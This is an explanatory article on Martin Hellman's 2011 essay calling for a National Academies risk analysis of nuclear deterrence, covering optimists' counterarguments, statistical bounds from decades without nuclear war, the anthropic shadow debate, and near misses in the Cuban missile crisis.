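# Martin Hellman's "How Risky Is Nuclear Optimism?": the argument and the responses to it

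## What did Hellman's essay propose, and what was it arguing against?

*How Risky Is Nuclear Optimism?* is an essay by Martin Hellman, a professor emeritus of electrical engineering at Stanford University. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine about nuclear weapons and other man-made dangers, published it in March 2011. Hellman asks whether society's calm about nuclear weapons is justified. He proposes that Congress ask the National Academies, the bodies of scientists, engineers and physicians that advise the US government, for a risk analysis of nuclear deterrence, which would estimate how likely deterrence is to fail using engineering methods.

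Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. In *Interviews* (*Journal of Policy & Strategy*, 2021), a supporter of the policy described its core as uncomplicated: an adversary's leaders must believe that the United States can destroy what they value most, so that a nuclear attack never looks worthwhile. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Nuclear optimism is the view that the weapons themselves keep this peace, and that the present risk of nuclear war is acceptably low.

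### The proposal

Hellman infers society's optimism from its resistance to even minor changes in its nuclear posture (how many weapons it keeps, how ready they are, when it would fire them). He concludes that society sees little or no risk in the status quo. That inference is a bit hasty, because someone may find the present frightening and still think every alternative worse. Hellman later described the opponents of change more fully in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020), a submission to a later Academies study. He wrote that they regard the current risk as acceptable and necessary, and fear that the proposed changes would raise it.

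Still, nobody can call an alternative riskier than the present without some idea of how risky the present is. Hellman had made this point in a short article of May 2008, after searching the literature and finding no estimate of how often deterrence should be expected to fail. He added that defenders of the status quo could attack a test-ban treaty as too risky, but he saw no way for them to attack a study for that reason.

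Hellman chose the National Academies because they often give the government impartial advice on such matters. When the essay came out, they were studying the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the 2010 explosion of a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico and the oil spill that followed. Hellman took that study as his precedent, with one major difference. The Academies studied the oil spill after it had happened, but with deterrence, he wrote, it is essential to reduce the risk before disaster strikes. After a full-scale nuclear war, there might be no evidence to examine and no investigators left to examine it.

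An early study would have no failure to examine. According to Stanford's summary of the essay, Hellman's answer is that risk analysis can get much more information out of the existing record than first seems possible. The summary also states that he wanted Congress to both authorize and fund the study. Hellman described a practical reason for this in a 2014 interview, later published by Columbia University's K1 Project (2016). He had taken the idea to past and current Academies presidents, who supported it but told him that Congress would have to authorize it and pay for it, partly for the money and partly for political cover.

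Before he turned to nuclear risk, Hellman co-invented public key cryptography, which lets two people who have never shared a secret key exchange private messages and now protects banking and much other internet traffic. In the interview, he credited his wife with shifting his interests to war and peace. In the early 1980s she drew him into a group founded by Harry Rathbun, a retired Stanford professor, and Rathbun's wife, Emilia. Hellman came to ask how to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has not yet occurred, and he "stumbled on" risk analysis, by then a well-established engineering discipline.

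The 2011 essay came in the middle of this effort. In "Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence", published in an engineering honor society's magazine in spring 2008, Hellman made a preliminary estimate of the risk from only one way deterrence might fail. A related statement called for in-depth studies by the international scientific community. By 2011 he had narrowed the request to a study for Congress by a single body. By 2020 he still wanted risk analysis to find ways to reduce the danger, but for a first estimate of its size he now preferred a simpler argument, accurate only to the nearest power of ten.

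### Annual risk and risk analysis

People often ask Hellman for the probability of a nuclear war. In *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, an autumn 2012 handout for his Stanford University students, he explained that this question has no answer unless it specifies a period of time. It is better to ask for the annual risk, which is the probability that a war begins in a given year. Because most people find small percentages hard to think about, Hellman also uses the inverse, which he calls the time horizon. An annual risk of 0.1% is a time horizon of 1,000 years.

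Small annual risks add up. If the risk of war is *p* every year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 0.1% a year, this comes to about 1% over a decade and nearly 10% over a century. At 1% a year, it is about 63% over a century.

The real risk varies from year to year. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a book chapter from about 2021, Hellman judges that the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, the standoff over Soviet missiles in Cuba, probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. He still uses the constant-risk model for the future because nobody can predict when the next such month will come.

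The handout also contains a table of equivalents, which Hellman worked out roughly, on the assumption that a full-scale war would kill most people:

| Time horizon | Annual risk | Chance that a child born today dies in a nuclear war | Nuclear power plants around your town with the same risk | Skydiving with the same risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | almost 100% | 100,000 | 30 jumps a day |
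| 100 years | 1% | 50% | 10,000 | 3 jumps a day |
| 1,000 years | 0.1% | 10% | 1,000 | twice a week |
| 10,000 years | 0.01% | 1% | 100 | once a month |
| 100,000 years | 0.001% | 0.1% | 10 | once a year |

The power-plant column relies on a design target of at most one chance in a million of catastrophic failure per plant per year, and engineers do not always meet such targets. Hellman suspected that the vast majority of people would reject any time horizon shorter than 10,000 years. This figure was a guess, but judging a risk "acceptably low" requires some such threshold.

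Risk analysis is the method for estimating *p* when the disaster has never happened. Engineers split the disaster into a sequence of smaller failures, called an accident chain, and estimate each step separately. Suppose events that could start a chain occur *λ* times a year, and the later steps have probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, each given that the earlier steps have happened. The chain then produces about *λ* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … disasters a year, and adding up all the chains gives the total. This helps because the early steps may have happened often enough for engineers to count them, even if the last one never has.

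Hellman's usual illustration is the Concorde, the supersonic airliner. Until July 2000 it had never had a fatal crash, and on that record it looked like the safest airliner in the world. That month one crashed, killing everyone on board, and because Concordes had made so few flights, a single accident gave the plane the worst record. In the accident chain, a tire hit debris on the runway and burst, the burst tire ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the fire brought down the plane. The first two steps had happened before. Hellman told the K1 Project that Concorde tires had been failing about sixty times as often as those of other jets, and that more than a tenth of those failures had led to fuel leaks. He strongly suspects that a full analysis would have shown the plane to be too risky to fly, though nobody had done one as of that interview, and the right chain is easier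 to identify in hindsight.

Hellman concedes that nuclear deterrence is harder to analyze than an airplane. Crises vary in severity, whereas a cooling pump in a power plant either works or doesn't, and it is often hard to tell which of two crises was more dangerous. Human decisions also matter at every step. He argues that even an estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten or a hundred would be useful, because opinions about the risk differ so widely.

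### The optimists' case

Scholars usually use "optimism" for a stronger view than the one Hellman describes in his abstract. Knopf (2002), in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, describes a school of thought which holds that the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries carries virtually no risk that anyone will detonate one, and may even be desirable if it happens gradually. The classic statement is a 1981 paper by the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, subtitled "More May Be Better". Hellman used the word in roughly this sense in a 2009 reply to the optimists, published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation. The optimism he attributes to society in 2011 is weaker and much more widespread. A person can hold it by seeing little danger in American and Russian weapons, even while dreading an Iranian bomb.

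In 2009, 64 years after Hiroshima, Waltz pointed out that "there has not been any war among nuclear states", which he considered to be against all historical precedent. In The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, he called the absence of war among nuclear states the only proposition about international politics that has passed every historical test. He argued that leaders worry about losing a conventional war but fear annihilation in a nuclear one, which makes even reckless leaders careful. Stalin and Mao both had the bomb and neither used it. The optimists also think a stable balance is easy to build, as Knopf explains, because the weapons are small and easy to hide, and an attacker who isn't certain of destroying all of them has good reason not to try. Waltz expected that if nuclear weapons were abolished, countries would cheat, and then rush to rearm as soon as one of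 them felt threatened.

The journalist Jonathan Tepperman brought this case to a wide audience in Newsweek's *How Nuclear Weapons Can Keep You Safe* (2009), a few weeks before President Obama was to lead a United Nations summit on nuclear disarmament. Tepperman assumed that states are rational at some basic level and start wars only when they expect to win with acceptable losses. In answer to the standard worries, he argued that North Korea and Iran are no crazier than Stalin's Soviet Union or Mao's China. He thought a regime would be mad to give terrorists the weapon it relies on for survival, because Washington would treat an attack by them as an attack by the regime. He also pointed out that China kept its weapons secure through the chaos of the Cultural Revolution. Even the near misses reassured him, because very different leaders had backed away from nuclear war each time.

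This is a serious argument, and the long absence of great-power war does need explaining. But some of its evidence is disputed. Tepperman and Waltz both cite India and Pakistan, which fought three wars before their 1998 nuclear tests. Tepperman counts no wars between them afterwards and treats the 1999 fighting in Kashmir as a limited skirmish, while Hellman lists it as a war. If Hellman is right, nuclear weapons have failed at least once to prevent a war between two countries that had them.

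The two sides disagree even more about the near misses. *Deterred From Logic on Nukes*, a rejoinder to Tepperman in the New Republic, argues that without nuclear weapons there would have been no Cuban missile crisis. Neither government had wanted to come close to war, and during the crisis neither fully controlled its own forces. A Soviet officer shot down an American reconnaissance plane against Khrushchev's orders, and the US Air Force went ahead with a scheduled missile test over the Pacific. Tepperman explains why a leader would not choose nuclear war, but his argument applies less well to a war that nobody chooses. The political scientist Scott Sagan, Waltz's main opponent, expects that kind of war to result from accidents and the habits of military organizations.

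Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) points out that Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time. Knopf argues that social scientists prefer the theory whose predictions come true more often, but that theory may still be a bad guide to policy if the few cases it gets wrong are nuclear wars.

Tepperman described a "scary bargain", in which the world accepts a small chance of something extremely bad in exchange for a much bigger chance of avoiding a large conventional war. He thought the bet might well be rational, "especially if that first risk is very small indeed." He puts the deaths of the Second World War at 50 to 70 million, and Hellman puts those of a full-scale nuclear war at more than a billion. If nuclear weapons prevent one war on the scale of the Second World War every century, an assumption generous to the optimists, the bargain breaks even in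 expected deaths at an annual risk of about 0.06%, or one nuclear war every 1,700 years on average. Anyone who thinks the end of civilization is worse than the sum of its deaths will want a lower risk. The optimists' own argument therefore depends on the number that Hellman wanted the Academies to estimate. Tepperman even called for "coldblooded calculations" of the danger, and Hellman responded in 2009 with a statistical argument that 64 years without nuclear war justify much less confidence than they seem to.

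### Schlesinger and McNamara

In his later writings, Hellman presents the disagreement through the views of two former US secretaries of defense. James Schlesinger said in a *Wall Street Journal* interview, excerpted in RealClearWorld's *Why We Don't Want a Nuclear-Free World* (2009), that the United States would need a strong deterrent for decades at least, and in his judgment "more or less in perpetuity." Robert McNamara, secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, took the opposite view in the 2003 documentary *The Fog of War*, saying that "the indefinite combination of human fallibility and nuclear weapons will destroy nations."

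Hellman takes Schlesinger to mean that the risk is acceptable. Schlesinger's quoted words don't quite support that reading, since he could believe that deterrence is unavoidable without believing that it is safe. In the longer quotation in Outside the Beltway's *No "No Nukes"*, he argued that abolition is a fantasy, a product of "American utopianism and American parochialism", and compared it to the pact of the late 1920s that renounced war.

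McNamara's claim is easy to defend because it covers an "indefinite" period, and under the constant-risk model any annual risk above zero eventually leads to war. The practical question is how long that would take. If deterrence has a one in 100 million chance of failing each year, comparable to the chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact, Hellman would accept the risk, and deterrence could continue in perpetuity, as Schlesinger envisions. If the chance is 1% a year, a child born today is more likely than not to experience a nuclear war in their lifetime.

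## How much can decades without nuclear war tell us?

Waltz and Tepperman base much of their case on the decades without nuclear war since 1945. People who doubt that case tend to conflate three points. The first is that a short record without failures is weak evidence. The second is that a risk that looks small in any one year adds up over a lifetime. The third is that survivors can only look back on a history that somebody lived through, so the past may look safer to them than it was.

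Hellman makes the point about weak evidence in articles from 2008 and 2009, and the argument about accumulating risk in texts from 2008 to 2021. Other authors make the point about survivors. None of these three points appears in the abstract of Hellman's 2011 essay, where he only argues for a study.

### The highest risk the record allows

In his 2009 reply to Tepperman, published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, Hellman wrote that people could project the 64 years without nuclear use no more than 21 years into the future at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence, which he thought more appropriate because the fate of the earth was at stake, the limit was 14 years. He didn't show his calculation, but a standard one gives both figures.

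Suppose the annual risk is a constant *r*. The chance of getting through 64 years without a war is then about exp(−64*r*). The higher the risk, the less likely a clean record becomes, and at some point it is so unlikely that a statistician would reject that value of *r*. At 95% confidence the cut-off is a 5% chance:

exp(−64*r*) = 0.05, so *r* = ln(20) / 64 ≈ 0.047

That is 4.7% a year, or a time horizon of 21 years. A cut-off of 1% gives 7.2% a year and 14 years. With the 5% cut-off, the highest annual risk compatible with *n* years without nuclear war is about 3/*n*, because ln(20) is about 3. For the 81 years to 2026, that limit is 3.7% a year, or a time horizon of 27 years. Starting the count in 1955, as Hellman did in 2021, raises the limit to 4.2%.

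This figure is an upper limit on the risk, though it is easy to mistake for an estimate. A risk of zero fits a record with no nuclear war better than any other value does. Hellman was clearer about this in a 2008 article, also published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which imagines a weighted coin landing on tails fifty times in a row. At 95% confidence, the chance of heads is between zero and 6% per toss. If each toss stands for a year of deterrence, the yearly risk could be one in a billion, which he would accept for a few more years, or it could be as high as 6%, which is like playing Russian roulette once a year with a 16-chamber revolver.

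The 2009 wording is less careful. If the risk were 4.7% a year, the average wait for a war would be 21 years, and the world would have only a 37% chance of lasting that long. Anyone who wanted a 95% chance of survival even in this worst case could count on about 13 months. Hellman's 14 years ran out in 2023 without a nuclear war, but that doesn't refute him, because his claim was about what the data could justify, and he had added that the world might last much longer.

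Hellman's example of the same mistake is the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers tried to delay its launch on an unusually cold morning in January 1986 because cold had made hot gas more likely to burn partway through the O-rings, the seals in the booster rockets. According to Hellman, the NASA officials responsible took 23 successful launches (the usual count is 24) as ample evidence that the next one would be safe. The seals failed and the crew died.

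Twenty-three successful shuttle launches are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 12% per launch, or about one in eight. The record in 1986 was therefore too short to show that the shuttle was safe. By the time it retired in 2011, the shuttle had flown 135 missions and lost two, a rate of about 1.5%. The 12% upper limit was about eight times that, so anyone who had read it as an estimate would have greatly overestimated the risk. NASA should have worried most about the damage to the seals on earlier flights, which a count of successes leaves out.

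Laplace's rule of succession gives an estimate. It assumes that we start with no idea of an event's probability and treat every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If the event has not happened in *n* trials, the chance that it happens on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). If each of the 81 years without nuclear war counts as a trial, the chance of nuclear war in the next year is 1/83, or about 1.2%.

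This estimate is close to the 1% a year that Hellman reaches by a different method, but the agreement is only weak support for either figure. Laplace's method starts by assuming that an annual risk above 50% is as likely as one below 50%, which few people would have believed even in 1945. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting assumption, puts more weight on values near 0 and 100% and lowers the estimate to 0.6%. With so little data, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. The ceiling's main advantage is that it needs no such assumption, but it is also less informative.

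It is more useful to compare how well different levels of risk fit the record. At 10% a year, the chance of 81 years without nuclear war is about 0.02%, so the record nearly rules that risk out. The chance is about 44% at 1% a year and about 92% at 0.1%. Someone who initially thought 1% and 0.1% equally likely should now put about 68% on the lower figure. That shift favours the optimists, but it is small for eight decades of evidence. The record is even less help in distinguishing between risks below 0.1%, since an annual risk of one in 100 million fits it only slightly better than one in a thousand.

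Hellman's later texts use the record in the same way, to argue that a risk of 10% a year is probably too high. In 2021 he calculated that, at that risk, the chance of going 66 years without nuclear war would be about one in a thousand, which he called rare but not miraculous. At 3% a year, the chance is 13%. A former senior defense official from the Trump administration had told Hellman that he wouldn't rule out 10%.

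Steward's *Assessing The Uncertainty Of Nuclear Deterrence* (2017), written at the US Air Force's Air War College, also finds that history is consistent with one nuclear war every 100 years. Steward counts only three crises in which nuclear war was a credible threat: the Cuban missile crisis, the 1973 Yom Kippur War between Israel and its Arab neighbors, and the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan. If each had a 50% chance of ending in nuclear war, there would still have been a one in eight chance that none of them did.

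Optimists may answer that the comparison matters more than the absolute risk, since they claim that nuclear weapons prevent wars that would otherwise happen. This claim has some support. By Steward's count, nuclear powers made up less than 4% of the world's countries and took part in about a fifth of its wars after 1946, yet apart from Kargil they never fought each other.

But it is hard to turn this pattern into a number, because there are few pairs of nuclear rivals and ordinary statistical methods fail when an event never occurs. Steward describes an attempt by Robert Rauchhaus, who found that pairs of countries without nuclear weapons were between 893,000 and 8.5 million times more likely to go to war than pairs with them. Steward finds this unconvincing. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller handled the absence of wars more carefully, and their best estimate was that non-nuclear pairs are 1.6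 times as likely to fight, with a 95% range from 0.09 to 30. That estimate does not count Kargil as a war, a classification that depends on about a hundred battlefield deaths. If Kargil is counted, the best estimate drops to 0.47, which would make nuclear pairs more likely to fight, though the range still runs from 0.08 to 3.

### How small risks add up

None of this shows how large the risk is, and neither does the argument from accumulation, which starts from a given annual risk and calculates the cumulative risk over a longer period.

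Hellman, a glider pilot, illustrated this in the 2008 article with a stunt called the high-speed low pass. The pilot dives from about 2,000 feet, skims the runway at 150 miles an hour, then uses the speed to climb and turn for a landing. In still air, the glider is certain to gain enough height for the turn. A friend of Hellman's had done it safely many times before he hit a strong downdraft. He landed unhurt but gave up the maneuver. Hellman thinks of it as "99.9% safe" and won't do it. At that level of risk, a pilot who does it a hundred times has roughly a 10% chance of being killed, yet each safe landing makes him less afraid.

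The formula from the previous section, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, gives the corresponding chance of nuclear war. The table shows this chance over 85 years, which Hellman uses as the life expectancy of a child born today, alongside the chance of having had no nuclear war so far.

| Annual risk | Chance of 81 years without a war | Chance of a war within 85 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 8% |
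| 1% | 44% | 57% |
| 3% | 8% | 92% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 99.99% |

Decades without nuclear war would look much the same whether the annual risk were 0.1% or 1%, but the future risk would differ a great deal. At the ceiling of 3.7% a year, a child born today would have a 96% chance of seeing a nuclear war in their lifetime. The record alone is therefore consistent with a lifetime risk anywhere from almost nothing to 96%.

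Hellman's comparisons with skydiving and nuclear power plants serve the same purpose for people who don't think in percentages. In the handout for his Stanford University students, he assumes that one skydiving jump in 100,000 is fatal, and adds that the whole world is in the harness with the jumper. In the 2008 article, he asks readers to imagine two nuclear plants beside their home, then a ring of four around those, then larger and larger rings until there are thousands.

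These comparisons help readers grasp a risk of a given size, but they are not evidence that the risk is that size. They also persuade partly through readers' feelings about skydiving and reactors. In the 2008 article, Hellman overstates the arithmetic when he writes that 1% a year means "almost certain destruction" within his grandchildren's lifetimes. At that rate, the chance of war would take about 300 years to reach 95%. In 2021 he correctly described it as worse-than-even odds over a lifetime.

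Cumulative risk also grows a little more slowly when the annual risk is uncertain. A fixed risk of 1.2% a year adds up to 64% over 85 years. Laplace's rule also starts at 1.2% but gives a total of 51%, because it lowers the estimate after each further year without nuclear war.

### Does the risk stay constant?

All the lifetime figures in the table assume that the risk is the same every year, though Hellman knows it isn't. He assigns more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955 to the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis, which made up only 0.13% of that period, as he notes in his 2021 chapter. On those figures, that month was about 80 times as dangerous as an average one. In 2020, Hellman called a constant-risk model reasonable and "perhaps the only one possible," because nobody can predict the next crisis.

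The defense works for ups and downs of this kind. If the risk varies from year to year, the chance of avoiding war is roughly exp(−*S*), where *S* is the sum of the annual risks. It makes no difference whether the danger comes in sudden peaks or is spread evenly, as long as the total is the same. By the same reasoning, the 3.7% ceiling limits the average risk since 1945. It applies to the future only if the future is about as dangerous as the past.

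Suppose the annual risk of nuclear war is 1% now and halves every decade. If it falls smoothly, the annual risks add up to about 0.144 over all future time, and the chance that a nuclear war ever happens is about 13%. If it drops in steps at the end of each decade, the chance is about 18%. If the risk instead stays at 1% a year, war is certain eventually. The record can't show whether the risk is constant or falling, because 81 years without nuclear war are unsurprising in either case.

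Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, states the condition more carefully than most, writing that even a very low annual risk makes catastrophe nearly certain over enough years if it is "nondecreasing." But a decreasing risk can have the same result if it falls too slowly. Laplace's estimate falls with every year without nuclear war, from 1/83 to 1/84 and so on, yet those fractions add up without limit, so war is still certain eventually. The halving also has to continue, because if the risk levels off above zero, war again becomes certain eventually.

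Hellman wouldn't necessarily disagree with any of this. In another 2008 piece for the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, he proposed halving the threat, and then halving it "again, and again, and again." He wanted a thousandfold reduction, which takes about ten halvings, or a century at one per decade. Starting early would lower the total chance of war, which is 13% if a 1% annual risk begins to halve immediately, but 29% if it stays at 1% for twenty years first.

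The accumulation argument is a strong objection to leaving the risk where it is, if that is anywhere near 1% a year, but a weaker objection to relying on deterrence for a few more decades while making it safer. In a note to the 2021 chapter, Hellman limits his estimate to "at most the next few decades", so it does not cover McNamara's "indefinite" future. A constant risk is a fair approximation over a few decades.

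### Do survivors see a biased record?

An observation selection effect is a distortion that occurs because only survivors can examine the evidence. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that it makes people underestimate the risk of catastrophes that could have wiped them out. They mainly discuss natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, whose frequency scientists often infer from traces in the ground.

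In their simplest model, *P* is the chance that a catastrophe happens in some past period, and *Q* is the chance that humanity survives it. If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, then out of 100 planets, the catastrophe strikes 50 and leaves survivors on only five of them. Those five and the 50 planets that were not struck make 55 that still have inhabitants to study the past. Only five of the 55, or 9%, have a catastrophe in their history, while the true chance was 50%, which is 5.5 times as high.

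In general the factor is (1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*, which grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates from history for events that would certainly kill everyone. If nuclear war were such an event, survivors would see 81 years without one whether the risk was 0.1% or 10%, so the record would support neither the zero-failure ceiling nor the optimists' case.

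The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this reasoning in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). Thomas points out that the inhabitants of a planet know both what their historical record contains and that life there has lasted long enough for someone to read it. Long survival is much more likely where catastrophes are rare, so it is itself evidence of a low risk. Thomas argues that this evidence cancels the bias exactly, and that the observed frequency of catastrophes is a sound guide to their true frequency when the record is long enough.

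He imagines Jack, who lives on an Earth that has occasional supervolcanoes, and Jill, who lives on a Mars where nothing can wipe out the population. Jill studies Earth's history from a distance. She would be alive whatever happened on Earth, so no selection effect applies to her, and she can treat a long run without a fatal eruption as ordinary evidence that such eruptions are rare. Jack has the same information about Earth and differs from Jill only in who he is, so it is hard to see why he should reach a different conclusion about the volcanoes.

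The cancellation also follows from the probabilities. Once the number of eruptions is known, the chance that none was fatal depends on how deadly eruptions are and not on how often they happen, so learning that none was fatal gives no further evidence about their rate. Thomas admits that one step is open to dispute. Suppose Jill didn't yet know which person she was. She would be more likely to turn out to be Jill if few people ever lived than if many did, so learning that she is Jill would favor histories in which a fatal eruption kept the number down. If her beliefs matched the known chances before she learned this, they wouldn't afterwards. Thomas thinks beliefs need to match the chances only in normal situations, where people know who they are, and that everyday reasoning about coins shouldn't depend on such puzzles, which seems sensible.

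If Thomas is right, 81 years without nuclear war count as ordinary evidence, and the 3.7% ceiling holds. But that doesn't make the evidence strong, because Thomas's result is about long records and this record is short.

The dispute may matter less for nuclear war, because the bias arises only if a catastrophe could leave no survivors. Ćirković and colleagues list global nuclear war among the risks that could end humanity, but say little about it. Scouras, an analyst at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, maintains that billions might die but that there is no credible scenario in which humans fail to survive and repopulate the earth. If *Q* is 1, the factor in the formula is also 1, and there is no bias to correct.

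A defender of the selection effect could reply that a war would leave fewer people to look back, and read *Q* as the share of people who survive instead of humanity's chance of surviving. If a war kills half of everyone and the annual risk is 1%, the chance of a war in 81 years is about 56%, and the formula gives a factor of about 1.4. But this reading stretches the original model, and the survivors would know that there had been a war. The correction is also small compared with the tenfold difference between annual risks of 0.1% and 1%, which we can barely detect from the record.

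## How did Hellman get a number from near misses?

A count of years without nuclear war doesn't show how close each year came to one. In his 2021 chapter, Hellman returns to the coin that lands on tails for every year without nuclear war. If the coin dropped flat every time, it is probably weighted heavily towards tails. We should be less confident of that if it once teetered on its edge before landing on tails. Hellman thinks it teetered during the Cuban missile crisis and wobbled on many other occasions.

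Risk analysis applies this intuition by separating how often dangerous crises occur from how likely each one is to end in war. The absence of war limits only how large the product of the two can be, but near misses offer some evidence about each.

The Concorde shows how much near misses can add to a risk estimate. In his 2020 submission to the National Academies, Hellman gave the figures from before the crash: 57 tire failures in 83,941 flights, six of which punctured a fuel tank, or about one punctured tank per 14,000 flights. None of the six had caused a fire or a crash, so an analyst would have had to estimate the chances of those some other way. Hellman suggested using data from ordinary jets and adjusting it for the Concorde's airflow and likely sources of ignition.

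If one punctured tank in ten had led to a fatal fire, the plane would have crashed about once in 140,000 flights. At one in a hundred, it would have crashed about once in 1.4 million. Counting tire failures narrows the problem, but the estimate still depends on a probability that nobody had measured. The tires needed attention in either case. Hellman argues that engineers could have seen this without calculating the chance of a crash, but Michelin didn't introduce a safer tire until a year after the fatal crash.

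### The 2008 calculation

The abstract of Hellman's 2011 essay contains no estimate. The one he had published in *Risk analysis of nuclear deterrence* (2008) covers only a crisis over Cuba, and he explained the arithmetic in his 2012 Stanford University handout:

| Step | Hellman's figure | Basis | Risk so far, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start a Cuban crisis | 3 times in 50 years | Historical count | 6% |
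| It becomes a major crisis | 1 in 3 | Historical count | 2% |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10–50% | Judgment | 0.2–1% |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10–50% | Judgment | 0.02–0.5% |

The three events were the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threats in the 1980s to reimpose a naval blockade on Cuba, and the American plan for missile defenses in Eastern Europe. Only the missiles in Turkey led to a major crisis, by helping to prompt the Soviet deployment in Cuba. The missile defense plan's connection to Cuba became clearer a few months after the paper came out. In July 2008, some in the Russian military threatened to respond to the plan by basing nuclear-capable bombers in Cuba, and an American general told the Senate that this would cross a red line.

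The 2% annual rate in the first half of the table depends entirely on the Cuban missile crisis, because the number of events cancels out. Three events in 50 years, times one crisis in three events, is one crisis in 50 years. If Hellman had found six such events, their rate would have doubled to 12% a year, the chance of one becoming a crisis would have halved to one in six, and the product would still have been 2%. One crisis in 50 years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 11% a year. Hellman allowed that someone could argue for 1% or 4%, a much narrower range.

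No nuclear power has used the weapons since its adversaries became able to retaliate, so the other two steps depend on judgment. To estimate the chance that a crisis leads to nuclear use, Hellman relied on what participants in the 1962 crisis had said about the odds, which he called a crude form of expert elicitation. He had almost nothing on which to base an estimate for the last step. He suspected that Kennedy and McNamara had been talking about full-scale war, in which case the last step is unnecessary and the annual risk is 0.2% to 1%. He included the step to avoid seeming alarmist.

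Hellman gave two different ranges for one of these inputs. In 2021 he recalled that his 2008 range for nuclear use had been 1% to 50%, but the handout gives 10% to 50%, as does a Stanford news report, *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (Blackman, 2009). The lower bound must have been 10%, because 1% would have produced a bottom figure of 0.002% a year, and Hellman reported 0.02% in his short article of May 2008. In 2021 he may have been remembering the participants' estimates, which did go down to 1%.

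J. Wesley Hines, a professor of nuclear engineering, found the method justified when IEEE Spectrum asked him to check it in 2008. According to the extract on Slashdot, he added that people could argue with the numbers.

Hellman calls his result a lower bound because it leaves out every cause of war except a Cuban crisis. It is a lower bound only if the figures he did include aren't too high. He also chose the one place where a crisis of that size had happened. When he later counted major crises anywhere in the world, he still found only one in 66 years, a rate of 1.5% a year, which is slightly lower than the 2% he had given Cuba alone. Including Berlin, Taiwan and other places adds lesser crises, but none as large as the Cuban one. The true risk may therefore exceed his range by less than one would expect from the long list of omitted causes.

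However, no list of accident chains is complete. A report from Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory where Scouras works, argues that nuclear deterrence is a complex system that can fail as a whole in ways nobody could predict from its parts.

In the handout, Hellman tells doubters that the exact inputs hardly matter. He says the risk is at least 1,000 times that of living beside a nuclear power plant, so even someone whose estimate is 100 times lower should want the risk cut by a factor of ten. But his own range starts at 200 times the risk of one plant. An estimate 100 times lower than that is only twice the risk of one plant, which makes the argument much weaker.

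### How dangerous was the Cuban missile crisis?

Hellman's estimate depends heavily on how close the 1962 crisis came to nuclear war, and the Americans who managed the crisis disagreed widely about that. Kennedy put the odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even," according to his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen. McNamara feared that he might not live to see another Saturday night. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, thought the odds were about 1%, and Douglas Dillon, another adviser, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange.

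Hellman discounted Bundy and Dillon because none of the Americans knew that a Soviet submarine carried a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. On October 27, US destroyers dropped small depth charges to force the submarine to the surface. The temperature inside was over 120 degrees Fahrenheit, and the captain thought war might already have begun. Vadim Orlov, a crew member, later said the captain ordered the torpedo readied before others calmed him down.

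The National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, calls Orlov's account of the order controversial. It also published a 1997 talk by Vasili Arkhipov, an officer who was there, and reads the talk as implicitly confirming that the captain could have used the torpedo. Hellman suggested in 2021 that a probability of around 25% for its use would not be unreasonable, since one of the two officers involved wanted to fire. That estimate relies on a very small sample, two people in an argument, and assumes that Orlov was right. But if it is even roughly correct, the 10% floor for nuclear use was too low.

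The Americans also didn't know about the battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba. The Soviet commander had 12 short-range rockets with nuclear warheads, along with dozens of nuclear cruise missiles that could have destroyed an invasion fleet. According to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), Soviet warheads were on the island from October 4 until December 1, and US intelligence never detected them. Meanwhile, the Joint Chiefs of Staff were recommending air strikes followed by an invasion, and Kennedy's staff had drafted a speech announcing that the strikes had taken place. McNamara later said an invasion force would almost surely have faced a nuclear attack.

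Moscow had decided to forbid its commander to use these weapons. Hellman replies that the commander could still physically fire them, and that his deputies had shot down an American plane without permission that week. Another Soviet officer, Commander Beloborodov, said of the battlefield weapons that "only madmen could unleash a nuclear war."

The hidden weapons would have made an invasion far more dangerous than Kennedy's advisers realized, but they don't show that an invasion was likely. Bundy may have underestimated the danger of invading and still been right that Kennedy would avoid it. But George Ball, another adviser, recalled that the group later agreed it would almost certainly have chosen wrongly if forced to decide within 48 hours. Kennedy had six days because newspapers agreed to hold the story.

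Hellman doubts that a president today would get that much time, which is part of his reply to people who consider 1962 out of date. He grants that nuclear weapons now have better safeguards, but doesn't think those safeguards would necessarily work under the pressure of a crisis. His example is the electronic locks that McNamara had installed on American Minuteman missiles. According to Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, Strategic Air Command set the codes to all zeros so that the locks couldn't delay a launch, and left them that way until 1977.

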